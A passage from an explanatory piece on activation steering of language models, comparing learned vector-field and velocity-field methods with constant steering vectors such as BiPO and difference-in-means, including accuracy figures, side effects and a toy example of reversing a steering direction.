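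It is less clear how much of this comes from the changing direction. For narcissism, steering at one layer with a changing direction left the accuracy at 50.2%, the same as without steering, and only the version with a shared space reached 90.2%. Li and colleagues also tried a linear f, whose gradient is nearly constant within a layer, and it averaged 51.0% on three of the behaviours. In their other results, the same behaviours averaged 50.4% without steering and 70.1% with difference-in-means. They interpret the linear version's low score as evidence that f has to be nonlinear, but that version barely steered, so its score is weak evidence about what a good constant vector could do.

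In written answers, a constant vector trained with BiPO, a 2024 method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, did nearly as well as the vector field. On a scale from 1 to 4, a judge model's ratings averaged 2.86 for the vector field, 2.82 for BiPO and 2.30 for difference-in-means. But BiPO had more side effects. Its wealth vector added talk of wealth to 24% of answers to unrelated factual questions at one strength and 82% at a higher one, while the vector field added it to none.

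In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a velocity field, which moves each activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. On AxBench, where prompting had outperformed every vector, they report scores of 1.015 and 1.113 on the two Gemma models and describe their method as the first learned one to beat prompting consistently. The learned paths were curved and differed between tokens, which suggests that straight lines are not the best routes through activation space. However, a flexible method may learn a curved path even where a straight one would have worked.

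These methods make reversal harder to interpret. With the Monday function, one full step against the gradient moves Tuesday to (0.25, 1.56), in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. It moves Thursday to (−2.80, 0.87), almost three times as far from the centre as any real day. Both steps lead away from Monday but end in different places, so there is no single reversed vector to inspect or label.
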